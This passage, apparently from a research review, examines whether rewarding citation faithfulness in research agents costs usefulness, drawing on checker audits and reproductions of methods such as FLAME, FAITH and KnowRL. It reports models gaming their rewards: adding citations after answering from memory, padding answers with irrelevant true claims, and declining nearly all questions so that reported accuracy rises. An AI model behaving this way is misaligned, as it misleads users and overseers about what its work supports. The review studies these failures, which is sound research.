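Whether the sentence passes depends on the checking rule. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a medical search agent with a reward that scores each claim by the single cited passage that supports it best. The comparison would fail this check, and a response with one failed claim gets no credit for a correct answer. The comparison could pass under DR Tulu's citation reward (Shao and colleagues), because the judge reads a claim's passages together. A loss of comparisons under the single-passage rule would therefore be a tuning cost.

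Joining the passages doesn't help with a real inference, such as the conclusion that exemptions explain the difference between the two cities. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* keeps DR Tulu's rule that reasoning steps need no citation. This avoids penalizing analysis, but it also lets an agent present a guess as a reasoning step. A stricter alternative is to ask the judge whether each conclusion follows from the cited claims, and to score that separately from whether the sources support those claims.

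If faithfulness means that a cited source must state every claim, some loss of insight is unavoidable. A better model wouldn't help, and more searching would help only if some source stated the conclusion. To measure how much of the loss comes from this definition, the developer can train once under it and once under a rule that also accepts inferences from the sources, keeping the reward weights the same, and compare insight scores at equal faithfulness. If insight recovers under the second rule, and people agree that the inferences are sound, the agent was capable of the analysis and the first reward had discouraged it.

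### Checkers that reject supported claims

A checker's mistakes can also make an accurate agent drop good claims. Amatya and colleagues audited their checker, VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence about each claim. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Among the claims they labelled the same way, about 97% of those VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were about 35% of those it had rejected.

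If those rates applied to the congestion draft, where the checker accepted 16 claims and rejected four, about 17 claims would actually have support, and the checker would have wrongly rejected about 8% of those. At that rate, it would reject at least one claim in a report with 20 supported claims about 82% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward would then give most such reports nothing, and the agent could improve its chances by writing fewer claims.

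The audit has limits. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of claims. The checker also had to find its own evidence. A citation checker reads the page that the agent cites, so it should make fewer mistakes of this kind, though a judge that sees only snippets, like DR Tulu's, can still make them.

A better checker would remove this loss, so it is a tuning cost. To measure it, a developer can sample claims that the agent made before training but no longer makes, and have people check them against the cited sources. If the sources support most of these claims, the reward is training the agent to leave out good material.

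### What checking costs

A developer who can't afford careful checking will check less often or use a weaker judge. Several teams have found ways to reduce the cost. Chen, Asai and colleagues made checking two to four times as fast by having their checker compare a whole answer with the retrieved documents in one pass instead of checking each claim. They also collected up to ten web pages per question before training, so the checker didn't have to search the web each time. A single pass works for short answers, but a report with 80 citations would probably need more than one.

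*Thomson* (2026) describes a research agent trained partly on questions and rubrics that subject experts wrote. Its developers extract the claims from each report once and reuse the list for every reward that needs it, such as relevance and factuality. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 100 examples that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the small model agreed with the human labels 91% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed 85% of the time. The sample is too small to say that the small model is better, but it doesn't look worse.

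The loss from checking therefore looks like a tuning cost, though a developer may not be able to afford to remove it. A developer could test this by briefly training two copies of the agent, one with the cheap checker and one with the expensive one, and having people score both. If the copies reach the same faithfulness and coverage, the cheaper checker isn't causing the loss.

### The case for a tuning cost

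The best evidence for a tuning cost comes from runs in which faithfulness and usefulness rose together. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer short questions by searching Wikipedia. Their method, VERITAS, gives a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and up to 0.05 for reasoning that properly uses the retrieved text. This measures the faithfulness of the agent's reasoning rather than that of a report's citations.

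The experiment compared two ways of introducing the extra reward. One applied it from the start, and the other waited for one pass through the training questions and then phased it in over half a pass. The accuracy figures are averages over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Faithfulness to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |
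| Faithfulness reward phased in | 44.7% | 0.697 |

Both versions beat the original on both scores, so training on answers alone had left the agent below its trade-off curve. But of the two, the more faithful version was less accurate, as a trade-off would predict. Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that an early faithfulness reward stops the agent from trying different ways of reasoning.

The gain in accuracy is small. Three further runs with new seeds averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%, which suggests that the gain isn't luck, although the original agent had no such repeats. The faithfulness gain is less certain, because the same small reward model scored faithfulness in both training and evaluation, so the agent may have learned what that model rewards. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the evaluation compares each answer with a known one.

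MedAgent-R1 is closer to a research agent because it writes an evidence summary in which every claim must cite a retrieved passage. Chen, Zhang and Cai first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate good examples, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. Rewarding little besides correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of uncited or unsupported claims from 16.5% to 31.8%. The agent seems to have learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

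They then gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary passed the citation check. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy averaged 75.1% over three seeds, about half a point higher than without the check. A score for how well the summary matched physician-written claims rose from 58.7 to 82.6. That score penalises extra claims as well as missing ones, so part of the rise may come from dropping bad claims, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The judge in the final evaluation was also a different model from the checker used in training.

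Other results support the same conclusion. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that search agents trained with both correct-answer rewards and evidence rubrics also did well on open-ended research questions. The all-or-nothing reward cut errors with almost no loss of win rate, and RACO reached a better trade-off curve than weighted sums did with the same model. The two copies of DR Tulu, one trained with the citation reward and one without, had similar overall scores.

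In its strongest form, the argument for a tuning cost is that developers keep finding settings that remove the loss. Agents trained without a faithfulness reward are usually far from their limits, so most developers should expect to improve citations without making reports less useful. When usefulness falls, the likely causes are a large weight on faithfulness, a reward for brevity, an unreliable checker, or a model that can't read more.

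### The case for a capability cost

The strongest challenge is that many published gains have not held up in independent tests. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods, first in their original settings where possible and then all on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method, and none substantially improved accuracy on the shared model.

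The result that bears most directly on helpfulness comes from retraining FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. FLAME first trains a model to imitate its own answers to factual questions, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. It ranks answers to factual questions by factual precision and other answers by how well they follow instructions. The original paper claimed that this made models more accurate without making them less helpful. The win rates below are against the standard version of the same two-stage training.

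| Training of the 70B model | Factual precision on biographies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation only | 53.9 | 26.1 |
| Standard imitation and preference pairs | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| Factual imitation only | 54.6 | 19.3 |
| FLAME | 54.2 | 37.7 |

FLAME was 2.6 points more accurate than the standard version, compared with the 5.6 points reported in the original paper. But its win rate was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. The factual imitation stage had lowered the win rate by almost seven points before the model saw any preference pairs. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, and they trained each version once. They say they can't tell which of these differences caused the loss.

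FAITH, another of the five, rewards a model according to an estimate of whether it knows the answer. On biographies, the model's average answer shrank from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision of any method but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. The collapse happened in the imitation stage, whose examples were short answers to quiz-like questions, so the training data fairly clearly caused it. The result also shows how misleading precision can be.

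A third case is the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which combines precision, detail and relevance. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. Asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 on the precision term and nothing for relevance. This example comes from a run without the relevance term, but a run with it behaved much the same because the term could add at most 0.1.

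Padding also makes published gains look larger than they are. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims, the precision of every method that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 15 points. These drops are an upper limit on the effect of padding, because the human audit found that only 55% of the claims removed by the relevance filter were actually irrelevant. A reward could address padding more directly. In *Thomson*, a judge labels each sentence as material (removing it would change the advice), supporting or non-essential. The reward is the average value of those labels, so padding lowers it.

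The strongest argument that the loss comes from limited capability is that the favourable results are the best of many attempts, and that scores which credit irrelevant claims exaggerate them. A model can only state what it knows or can find. Once it has stopped making careless errors, it can become more faithful only by dropping claims it can't support, and readers like the result less. On this view, the on-device study shows the limit, because a reward for writing can't add papers that the search missed.

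The reproduction is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it first seems. In its common comparison, the researchers trained small adapters on an 8B model instead of training the whole model, and they ran each method once. One method received only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. A method that hardly changed the model can't show the best trade-off the model could reach. None of the five models was a search agent, so none could look for a source when it was unsure.

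### What each reading has to explain

If the loss is a tuning cost, there must be a reason so few gains survived the rebuilding. Differences in settings explain some of it. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns 3*p* − 1 on average, so the model does better by declining whenever *p* is below two thirds. With the learning rate in the released code, the model declined almost every question. When it was trained on good examples first and used the paper's lower learning rate, it declined about 0.2% of them. The reward was the same in both cases, so the collapse into declining was a tuning cost.

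If avoiding the loss depends on a learning rate or data mixture that is wrong in the published materials, most developers will see the loss in practice. KnowRL's released model also declined 93% of one set of 500 factual questions. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric leaves out declined questions.

The same model improved on both measures in some controlled runs, which is hard to explain if the loss is a capability cost. In one such run, from the reproduction itself, FactAlign's released model made 32.4 supported claims per answer, up from 30.5 for the model it started from, and its unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. These models may have improved on both measures because they all had plenty of room to improve. MedAgent-R1, for example, invented or misused almost a third of its citations under the simpler reward.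 Even then, the loss would be avoidable until an agent gets close to its limit, and nobody has yet shown where that limit is for an agent that writes long reports.

A developer could test the two readings by training DR Tulu at several citation weights, starting from its final citation precision of about 90. If the remaining loss is a capability cost, coverage should fall as precision rises towards 100 under every combination rule, and recover when the agent can make more tool calls. If it is a tuning cost, at least one rule should raise precision further without reducing coverage, even with the original ten calls.
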